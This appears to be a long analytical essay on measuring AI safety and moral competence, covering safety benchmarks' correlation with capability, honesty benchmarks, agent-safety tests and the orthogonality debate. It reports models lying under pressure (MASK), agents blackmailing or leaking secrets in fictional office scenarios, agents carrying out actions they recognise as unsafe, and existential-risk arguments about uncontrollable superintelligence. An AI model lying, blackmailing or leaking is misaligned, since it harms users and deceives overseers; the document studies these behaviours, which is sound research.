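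A better test would be to change one property and see whether the other changes. If a developer can train a model to score higher on an ethics test while its mathematics and general knowledge stay the same, the ethics test measures something separate, even if the scores are highly correlated across models. Ren and colleagues have a similar idea when they call for "differential" progress, which means improving safety more than general capability.

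The other main objection is that a capable model may really be safer. A model that knows more pharmacology will recommend fewer fatal doses, which helps patients whether or not the improvement came from safety research. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but add that they could do more harm if used maliciously. They reply that if a safety property improves whenever models get bigger, it will probably improve without safety research, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. They base this on the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that methods that make use of growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken cleverer methods that don't.

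I doubt that this settles the matter, because a high correlation has two possible explanations that call for opposite responses.

A safety benchmark may correlate with general capability because the property it tests improves with capability, in which case researchers don't need to work on that property separately. The benchmark may also miss the property people were worried about, in which case they need a better test. Ren and colleagues mention this second possibility for alignment, where the feared failures are rare cases that tests of users' preferences would not reveal. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right.

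The sample is also small, at 26 models. The 82.2 per cent correlation for ETHICS has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 62 to 92, so that result is fairly secure. The −31.4 per cent correlation for jailbreaks written by people has an interval of about −64 to 11, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or zero. Eight of the 26 models belong to a single family, Qwen-1.5, which makes the real uncertainty larger. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the main analysis leaves out models whose weights aren't public, such as GPT-4o, because several of the tests need access to the model's internal probabilities.

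The correlations also depend on how developers train their models. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which lack the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The correlation for jailbreaks written by people was −79.2 per cent, compared with −31.4 per cent before, so more capable base models were much more likely to produce the harmful text. This may be partly because weak models often fail to produce anything useful to a criminal, and those failures are scored as safe.

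Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, that researchers try to design benchmarks with a low correlation, and that developers claim progress on safety only when safety has improved by more than capability. They don't trust researchers to correct for capability voluntarily. In work on whether image classifiers can cope with blurred or damaged pictures, the early measures controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks with the control built in, as it is in the RMS calibration error.

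A low correlation with capability is only a starting point because, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't necessarily reflect a benchmark's quality. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero with capability and with everything else.

### Lies and mistakes

Ren and some of the same co-authors later built a benchmark along these lines. TruthfulQA can't distinguish a lie from a mistaken belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts what the model says when it has no reason to deceive.

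One of the researchers' examples concerns whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). They first put the model in a situation where an honest answer would conflict with some other aim, such as writing a persuasive press statement. Then they ask about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. Another language model sorts the replies, and its results matched the researchers' own labels in 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150. A model has lied if it says under pressure that the rate was below 5 per cent but otherwise says it was above, whereas a model that says it was below both times is mistaken.

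"The MASK Benchmark: Disentangling Honesty From Accuracy in AI Systems" tested 30 models on 1,500 cases that pressure a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of them, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Among the 27 models whose training computation was known or estimated, the correlation with computation was 0.873 for accuracy and −0.599 for the honesty score, which is 100 per cent minus the share of lies.

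This seems to show that bigger models are less honest, but the score counts a model as honest whenever it doesn't lie. That includes evading the question and having no consistent belief, and small models often have no consistent belief. A reader of *The MASK Benchmark* in its shorter version on the website LessWrong raised this objection and proposed counting only the cases in which the model was clearly honest or clearly lying. The published results for four models show how much it can matter:

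| Model | Honest (%) | Lied (%) | Evaded or no belief (%) | 100 minus lies | Honest share of clear cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.0 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 64 |

The smallest model ranks first by the official score, though it gave no clear answer in nearly three-quarters of the cases. Claude ranks first by the reader's score, and GPT-4o ranks last by both.

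Ren, Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar check, excluding cases where a model had no belief, and found that the correlation between honesty and computation was still negative but weaker. When they also asked each question ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied at least once, the correlation disappeared. In the LessWrong version of *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are confident only that models don't become more honest as they grow, not that models become less honest. The weaker claim is well supported, and it is enough to show that greater accuracy doesn't automatically bring greater honesty, measured this way.

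Honesty scores also changed without the model getting any bigger, which is better evidence that they measure something separate from general capability. An instruction to be truthful raised the score of a small Llama 2 model by about 12 points, and adjusting the internal representations of a slightly larger one raised its score by about 13.

The pressure to lie in these cases often comes from the model's instructions, and following instructions is a skill. The *Safetywashing* study found a correlation of 57.8 per cent between capability and scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys simple requests such as a word limit. Larger models may therefore lie more partly because they follow instructions more reliably.

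### Newer models

Few developers of newer models have reported MASK scores, according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post that announces a replication but does not yet give results. Other studies have examined how safety relates to capability in models from 2024 and 2025.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily AI agents take harmful actions in areas such as cybersecurity. It reports a correlation of only about 10 per cent between safety and general capability. The paper measures capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had treated as a safety benchmark the year before. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most capable models in the comparison and among the most prone to harm, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less prone to it.

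Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, come closest to repeating the original study. They measured the capability of up to 22 models by averaging scores on MMLU and GPQA. Capability had a correlation of 60 per cent with success at simulated customer-service tasks, and −44 per cent with safety in a set of fictional office dramas where a model could resort to blackmail or leak secrets. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked secrets in 85 per cent of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1 per cent. When Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models, the correlation with safety in the office dramas weakened to −16 per cent. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 8 per cent to 34 per cent, whereas it was negative in the 2024 study. The two studies used different attacks and models, and the intervals are wide, so this is only a hint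 that the relation has changed.

Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample misleads. With seven models, they found a correlation of −64 per cent between two safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 2 per cent. About a quarter of random draws of seven from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 50 per cent, positive or negative.

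As with the Brier score, whether the R-Judge benchmark tracks general capability depends on how the answers are scored. The model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. About 53 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels everything unsafe catches all of them, with about 53 per cent of its alarms correct, and gets an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. F1 had a correlation of 76 per cent with MMLU, while the share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe had a correlation of 16 per cent with MMLU.

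In another benchmark, AgentHarm, testers ask a model to carry out harmful multi-step jobs, and its safety score is higher the less of each job it completes. Llama 3.1 8B, among the weakest models on GPQA, had the highest safety score. It may have refused more often than the others, or it may have tried and failed, which the scoring also counts as safe. A bank deciding whether to trust the model with customers' accounts might be satisfied either way, but a developer planning a more capable successor would need to know which it was.

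According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), several independent benchmarks have found agents that recognise an action as unsafe and carry it out anyway, and adding safety instructions to the prompt reduces unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 per cent. Some benchmarks also report preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

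Wang and colleagues found large differences between developers after adjusting for capability. The developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking test, and over half in the jailbreak test. The study included only a few models from each developer, and its capability measure may have been incomplete, but the result fits the idea that these scores reflect training choices as well as general ability.

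The Center for AI Safety, where most of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked, now ranks leading models on a Risk Index that relies largely on tests of conduct. According to its AI Safety Newsletter, the index averages six tests, including MASK, MACHIAVELLI, resistance to jailbreaks, and overconfidence on difficult academic questions. Testing conduct avoids rewarding a model simply for knowing more. But averaging lets a model make up for lying under pressure by being less overconfident on academic questions, and a newspaper and a physics department would probably weight those two differently.

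## Measuring competence where the standard of success is disputed

An engineer who miscalculates the load on a bridge will find out when it sags, even if every colleague has praised the design. A council that caps rents gets some similar feedback, since it can count how many flats developers build afterwards and how many tenants move out. But it cannot find out by counting whether the cap was just. Two residents could accept all the same figures and still disagree, one thinking the cap unjust because owners lost income they had a right to, and the other thinking it just because elderly tenants kept their homes.

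Competence is hard to measure when only people can judge success and they disagree about the standard, as informed people do about just policies and good essays. In engineering, physical results show whether a goal was met. An engineer may want a bridge to stand and a demolition crew may want it to fall, but both can see whether they succeeded. Standards that rest on custom can also be clear when people agree on them. Only custom makes "recieve" a mistake, yet hardly anyone disputes a spelling test.

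### What reality corrects

Some writers on AI risk think this difference makes a system's skills easier to get right than its values. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) says that very different kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as the same arithmetic applies to everyone's apples. He calls good thinking an "attractor well" because systems tend to develop it from many starting points. He calls what a system uses its thinking for a "free parameter", and says nothing comparable pulls the system towards the values its makers intended. Yudkowsky makes the same argument in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He writes that "reality hits back" when a belief is wrong, but it doesn't correct a choice of goals in the same way.

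*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, compares two habits that training might leave in a model. One is expecting logarithms to begin with the digit 2. If the model uses logarithms to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation will go wrong, and the model can trace the error and correct for the habit. The other is a tendency to make users psychologically dependent on the model. The model may detect this too, but the tendency doesn't make any calculation fail, and whether the model tries to change depends on its other goals.

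Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and the intelligence it produced also made moon landings possible. But people did not develop a comparable concern for leaving descendants, and they invented condoms. This is only one case, and Soares accepts that AI developers have a better chance than natural selection did because they can foresee such problems.

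The argument is about what a system will learn from experience, so it doesn't show which values are right, but it does matter for tests. Two capable systems that study rent caps should come to agree about how many flats developers will build, because they can check their forecasts against what gets built. They have no similar reason to agree about whether a cap is just, since only the markers can correct their answers to that question. But the markers' verdicts are also facts about the world, and a model that predicts them wrongly will lose marks, so training should make models good at predicting what markers approve of. Soares expects models to learn to answer moral questions as well as any other kind, and he thinks this is not much evidence either way about how hard it is to give them good goals.

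Beliefs and values differ less sharply than the slogan suggests. People rarely find out whether their beliefs about what Julius Caesar ate for breakfast are wrong, and some values do have practical consequences, since a landlord who didn't care about being paid would soon stop being a landlord. But that kind of pressure removes values that get in their owner's way, whether or not those values are just. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities, and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. If people keep supervising a system, much depends on who they are and how they grade its work.

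### Experts and voters

When no outcome settles a question, a tester can use expert verdicts as the answer key. Suppose ten ethicists judge a hundred dilemmas and split seven to three on every one, with each ethicist dissenting equally often. If the majority verdict counts as correct, every ethicist scores 70. A model that matches the majority every time scores 100 and looks like a better ethicist than any of them, though it has only shown that it can predict how ethicists vote. This scoring makes agreement with the profession's current views the goal, so an argument that would have changed the majority's mind earns no credit.

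How a tester measures agreement also matters. If people rate three acts 1, 3 and 5 for wrongness and a model rates them 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is perfect even though the model rates every act two points higher. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite a study of ChatGPT by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, which found weak agreement with human moral judgements once the researchers looked beyond correlation. They also cite a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in "perceived moral expertise", which reflects how the advice struck its readers.

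Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, so the goal it assumes is pleasing the people who vote. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want encouragement about their essays and 40 per cent want criticism. An encouraging model will beat a critical one by 60 votes to 40. If the site becomes popular with editors and the proportions reverse, the critical model will win by the same margin, although neither model has changed.

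Votes may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of voters rank three models P, Q, R, a third rank them Q, R, P, and the rest rank them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two votes to one. A single rating would have to give all three models the same score, though no voter thinks they are equally good.

Voters also judge an answer when they read it, so someone choosing between two pieces of advice about a divorce votes before knowing how either would turn out in court. The vote may partly reflect how the answer looks. Zhu and Lazar cite research showing that the later stages of training affect the length and formatting of a model's answers and how much it flatters its users. Such research doesn't establish how many votes a model gains by these means, and it isn't obvious that a tester should correct for them. A reader in a hurry may be better served by a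 list, so removing the effect of formatting replaces the voters' standard with the tester's.

### Marking the reasoning

Another approach is to grade the reasoning and leave the verdict open. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with doctorates or professional experience related to moral philosophy to write grading criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, about 23 for each. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria. One dilemma is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

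Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0. Suppose a dilemma had four criteria, with weights of 3, 2, 1 and −3. An answer that met the first two, missed the third and avoided the mistake in the fourth would get 8 of the 9 possible points, for a score of 89. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues used one with a worst-case F1 of 76 out of 100 against human graders. The best alternative reached 77 at about eighty times the cost.

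Chiu and colleagues checked whether the criteria favour one verdict. For 30 dilemmas, some experts wrote good arguments of about 500 words for one conclusion, and others wrote good arguments for the opposite one. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Arguments that experts deliberately wrote to be worse got significantly different scores. A check on 30 dilemmas could miss a small bias, but it is good evidence that a marking scheme can distinguish better from worse reasoning without deciding which conclusion is right.

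The criteria still build in other kinds of goals. Some mark down illegal or harmful advice, which would count against advising someone to hide refugees from a government that is deporting them. Others give credit for trading one consideration off against another, but someone who believes certain acts are forbidden whatever the benefits would see no trade-off to make. About 83 per cent of the experts were from the United States, Britain and Canada.

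The criteria for a helpful outcome favour concrete advice. Claude Opus 4.1 met 32 per cent of them and GPT-5-mini 71 per cent. Chiu and colleagues found that Claude's reasoning often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise". A counsellor who thinks people should reach their own decisions might prefer this approach.

Rankings also depended on which text the researchers scored. Chiu and colleagues' main results cover "thinking traces", the working that a model writes before its answer. Of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro met the smallest share of the criteria for logical reasoning, 27 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 met 51 per cent. When Zhu and Lazar scored the models' open-ended answers by the same criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 13 models with 75.1, and Claude Sonnet 4 came last with 63.4. Companies that don't publish their models usually release only a summary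 of the thinking, so Gemini may have lost marks for reasoning that the summary left out.

Longer texts have more chances to meet criteria, so Chiu and colleagues also report a version that multiplies each score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters. A model that scores 60 with 2,000 characters drops to 30, while one that scores 40 with 1,000 characters keeps its 40. The largest model was the best in none of the five families they compared before this correction, and in four of them after it. They justify the correction by arguing that people facing real dilemmas have limited time. This is a reasonable view of good deliberation, but a judge who values thoroughness could reject it.

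MoReBench scores correlated only weakly with Chatbot Arena ratings and with three tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding (−0.25 to 0.22), unlike the ethics tests whose scores rise with general capability. But the sample had only 14 models, so a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

### Faulty criteria or a higher standard

Zhu and Lazar attribute much of the models' poor showing to the marking criteria. The instructions for MoReBench required each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this rule and rewrite those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. The process altered 44 per cent of the criteria. Some of these had required an answer to do something "honestly" or had combined several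 requirements.

With the new criteria, the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 rose from 70.2 to 89.9, Claude Opus 4.6 from 73.0 to 90.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.6 to 88.9.

If everyone accepts the rule, rewriting the old criteria corrected a proxy error. But a philosopher who wrote "honestly" may have thought honesty separated a good answer from a passable one. In that case, the models have lowered the standard, and the scores would rise whether or not the models reason well. The new scores also hardly distinguish between models. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

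Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89 per cent of what the philosophers' criteria covered, and GPT-5.4's covered 88. The small model Mistral 7B scored only 54 on its open-ended answers, but its criteria covered 86 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations and that later training affects how well they organise them. The scores could also be close because the marking was too generous to tell a good list from a mediocre one.

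Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that only a model or only a philosopher listed. Across 11 models, 5,748 came only from a model and 2,542 only from a philosopher, a ratio of 2.3. Most of the models' additions concerned how to reason, such as framing a dilemma in a balanced way or admitting uncertainty. Without those two categories, the ratio is about 1.4. GPT-5.4 helped decide which considerations were unique, and it also had the highest ratio of any model, 4.4. Zhu and Lazar grant that someone might not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration.

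A comparison with people would be more informative. Zhu and Lazar say that without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether meeting 60 per cent of the criteria is better or worse than a person would do. The experts' own arguments for MoReBench averaged about 0.54, which gives a rough comparison. That suggests the models' original scores were not poor by human standards, although the experts' arguments covered only 30 dilemmas and were probably shorter than the models' answers.

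Some benchmarks state the goal they assume. *MORU* describes itself as a benchmark for "generalized moral compassion" and reports overall scores from 67.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.4 for GPT-5.2. Someone who thinks justice sometimes requires severity can tell from this description that the scores measure something other than what they consider good moral judgment. If the test were called "moral reasoning", they would have to study its criteria to find that out.

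### Rating arguments on both sides

The German psychologist Georg Lind tried to measure moral competence separately from moral opinions. His Moral Competence Test presents a dilemma, such as whether a doctor should help a dying patient end her life, with arguments on both sides. Test takers rate how acceptable each argument is. The score is the percentage of the variation in their ratings that is explained by the quality of the arguments.

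Suppose there are four arguments, a strong one and a weak one on each side. A rater who gives the strong arguments +3 and the weak ones −1, whichever side they support, scores 100, because quality explains every difference between the ratings. A rater who gives +3 to both arguments for the side they agree with and −1 to the others scores 0, because strong and weak arguments both average +1. A third rater, who considers both quality and side, gives +3 to the strong argument and +1 to the weak one on the side they agree with, and +1 and −1 on the other. The average rating is +1, and the squared distances from it add up to 8. The averages for strong arguments (+2) and weak ones (0) account for 4 of the 8, so the score is 50.

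The method is attractive because supporters and opponents of helping the patient to die can all score 100. But somebody has to decide which arguments are strong. Lind took his classification from Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who held that moral reasoning develops through six stages, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Someone who thinks Kohlberg undervalued loyalty to friends and family would not accept his stages as a scale of quality.

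The formula weakens this objection because it uses Kohlberg's groups but not their order. A rater who gives every weak argument +3 and every strong one −1 also scores 100, so a person who consistently puts loyalty first can score as high as one who puts universal principles first. Similarly, a mouse that always runs away from cheese gets a top score for goal-directedness. The score still depends on the groups, so a rater who judges arguments by whether their factual claims are true will score lower if true and false claims occur within the same group.

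The test also assumes that both sides deserve a hearing. Suppose a rater gives +3 and −1 to the strong and weak arguments on one side but finds the other side indefensible and gives both of its arguments −4. This rater scores 12. In a dispute over end-of-life care, these ratings may indicate bias, but most people would not think worse of someone who gave −4 to every argument for slavery.

### Stating an opponent's case

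In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of understanding in which each side judges whether an opponent can pass as one of its own. He made the proposal on Econlib in response to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Whoever fooled more voters would have shown better understanding. If readers could not tell the difference, an impostor would get about a sixth of the votes.

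Caplan called this an ideological Turing test, after the test in which a computer tries to pass for a person. Its built-in goal is to understand a position as its holders do, and scoring it doesn't require deciding whether they are right. The choice of judges is essential. One reader of Caplan's post suspected that a liberal pretending to be a conservative would find it much easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives. Another suggested that people with minority views have an advantage because they grow up surrounded by the majority's. Caplan wanted to compare people in the same field, since an economist who can't explain a political philosopher's views may never have studied political philosophy.

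Caplan also drew the stronger conclusion that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it. This is a weak inference even for people, who may reject a view because of their interests. It would be weaker still for language models, because a model trained on the writings of every party could probably pass for a member of most of them, and that would be no evidence about which party was right.

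### The reasons behind an answer

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that sounds like a Kantian may be reproducing what Kantians have written. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. A hospital would need some assurance that the model would behave well in cases unlike those it was tested on.

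Haas and colleagues propose a suite of adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. To test decisions about transplants, a tester might write some pairs of cases that differ only in a fact that should change the decision, and other pairs that differ only in a fact that should not. A model that had memorised suitable answers would probably miss some of the differences that matter and react to some that don't.

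Existing results suggest that models are vulnerable to such tests. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, GPT-4o did better than non-experts on standard cases, but the results differed in an experiment with novel cases. MINT Lab also points out that benchmarks reach different conclusions partly because researchers disagree about what moral competence is.

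Haas and colleagues count moral pluralism among the main difficulties and argue that it calls for a new standard for AI systems used around the world. It also affects their own definition, because judges may disagree about which considerations are morally relevant. If a tester changes a transplant patient's hair colour, everyone will agree that the decision should stay the same. If the tester changes the patient's age from 30 to 70, some judges will favour the younger patient because there are more years to save, and others will call that discrimination. Marking a model down either for reacting to age or for ignoring it therefore means taking a side in that dispute.

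### What can be scored without taking a side

Suppose a council asks two AI advisers whether to cap rents. A tester who has no view on rent caps can still score much of their work. The tester can compare their forecasts of rents and new building with what later happens, after choosing how to weigh errors. Landlords and tenants can each grade how well the advisers state their side's case. The tester can also repeat the question with a different street name or with its parts in a different order. Both sides would agree that these changes should not affect the advice, so an adviser whose recommendation flips has made a mistake by either side's standard.

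The tester can also check whether a recommendation fits a stated end. If the council says it cares most about keeping existing tenants in their homes, an adviser that recommends a policy likely to evict them has failed on the council's terms, whatever the tester thinks of those terms. Chiu and colleagues did something similar with 150 cases in which models had to reason within a named moral theory and were scored on criteria that experts wrote for that theory alone. The average score was 65.9 for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8 for Bentham's utilitarianism. It was 58.0 for Aristotle's ethics of virtue and 56.7 for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that benefit everyone. These scores don't depend on whether Kant was right, but they do depend on experts agreeing about what a Kantian should say, and Kantians have long disagreed about some cases, such as whether one may lie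 to a murderer.

Checking whether a conclusion follows from its reasons is harder to automate. Zhu and Lazar say that marking criteria like MoReBench's can't yet test for logical fallacies or for whether a recommendation coheres with the main argument. A person can still check for these problems. For example, if an adviser writes that tenants' security outweighs everything else and then recommends abolishing the cap, it should explain to the council why.

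None of these checks determines how much tenants' security should count against owners' income. Two advisers could forecast equally well, state both sides' cases to everyone's satisfaction, give consistent answers and reason without error, yet recommend opposite policies because they weigh those interests differently. Both would rank above an adviser that failed every check, but the council would have to choose between them by deciding what it wanted from the cap. Combining the checks into a single score would reopen the dispute, because somebody would have to weight them.

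## Whether intelligence includes choosing good ends

Two advisers who recommend opposite policies on rent caps may forecast, explain and reason equally well. Someone could still say that the adviser with the better aims is more intelligent, because working out what is worth aiming at takes intelligence. If that is right, a measure that takes goals as given leaves out part of intelligence.

Bostrom (2012) defends the opposite view in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that wants as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and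 an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition is instrumental, since it concerns only how well an agent gets what it wants. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with ordinary feelings about pain except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument requires only that such a man could be very good at planning around the preference, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

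The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that even someone who knew how to build a superintelligent AI might find it hard to give it a particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from the claim about what is possible to a stronger one about the goals that real AI systems are likely to have.

### One word in two premises

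Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument that relies on the thesis. In their reconstruction it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic possibility, and people could not control it.
2. An AI with any level of intelligence can have any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might lead to human extinction.

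Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. Bostrom's later book describes a superintelligence as far better than people in virtually every domain of interest. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the second premise would then cover only that part.

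They then try using one meaning throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, and someone raised to count sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. An AI that surpassed people in every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo isn't dangerous, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside the "frame" of the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that could change frames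 like the general would have general intelligence. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would realise that killing everyone would improve its chances at go, but never that some things matter more than go.

The general is a weaker example than she first appears, because she gives up the battle to win the war, and that aim never changes. Similarly, a program whose goal is to win at go has a reason to consider its electricity supply. It has no such reason to consider whether bribing an opponent is dishonourable, unless a reputation for bribery would make it lose games. So there is a principled distinction between considerations that bear on the goal and those that don't. Müller and Cannon's better example is an adult who lets a child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game, although such an adult presumably cared about the child before the game began.

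### What an agent would use to judge its own goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but says it would have to use that same goal to decide whether to change it, because it has no other criterion. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead would ask which choice led to more paperclips, and so would usually keep making paperclips.

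Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises the same difficulty about teaching values to a machine. Judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard, and if an agent had one, it would be natural to call that its final value.

Häggström describes a case in which the paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it and threatens to smash it, along with every paperclip in reach, unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström adds that an agent might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice designed partly to resist blackmail. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020),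 which he wrote with two colleagues, uses such cases to separate two versions of the thesis. The strong version, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in any environment, fails if the environment contains a captor like this one. The weak version requires only that each combination is possible in some environment.

Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a go-playing superintelligence supposedly couldn't have, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. Häggström answers that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. For example, a more intelligent agent can consider whether the moon consists of green cheese, but is less likely to conclude that it does. If "better" means "leads to more wins at go", the thought about promises is false, and a superintelligent player would reject it.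 If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the player could see that killing everyone would be worse and do it anyway, because it cares only about go.

The argument for existential risk seems to need only one kind of intelligence, not two as Müller and Cannon claim. An agent could have broad knowledge, foresight and a perfect understanding of moral arguments, and use all of them in pursuit of a bad goal. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

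Häggström's reply assumes that the agent has a definite final goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that an agent that did this had never been a paperclip maximiser, only an agent that makes paperclips until it finds a worthier goal. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because the dispute is partly about whether intelligent agents can have stable final goals. His answer also resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect planner, since one can always redescribe an agent's goal to fit whatever it does.

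Häggström thinks people differ from the maximiser because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. They try one aim after another, which he attributes to confusion rather than greater intelligence. A trained neural network may be more like a person in this respect. The CoinRun agent, for example, had one part that assigned a high value to the end wall and another that steered the agent straight through it. If an agent like that could reflect on its goals, Häggström's argument wouldn't predict which goals it would end up with.

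Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that the usual definitions of intelligence leave out how goals form. In their view, general intelligence begins well before an agent solves a problem, when it works out what the problem is. They also argue that a "universal goal" that includes all others couldn't fill the gap, because whatever served some of those goals would obstruct others. They are right about this omission in Legg and Hutter's definition, but an agent could be very skilled at forming its own goals and still form bad ones.

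### Whether a better reasoner would find better ends

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares this possibility with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all reach the same result from a correct proof. If morality is like that, an AI could adopt good values voluntarily. Choosing ends would then be a skill that agents could have to different degrees. A tester could in principle mark their choices right or wrong, but would need to know the answers already, which makes tests of moral competence hard to design.

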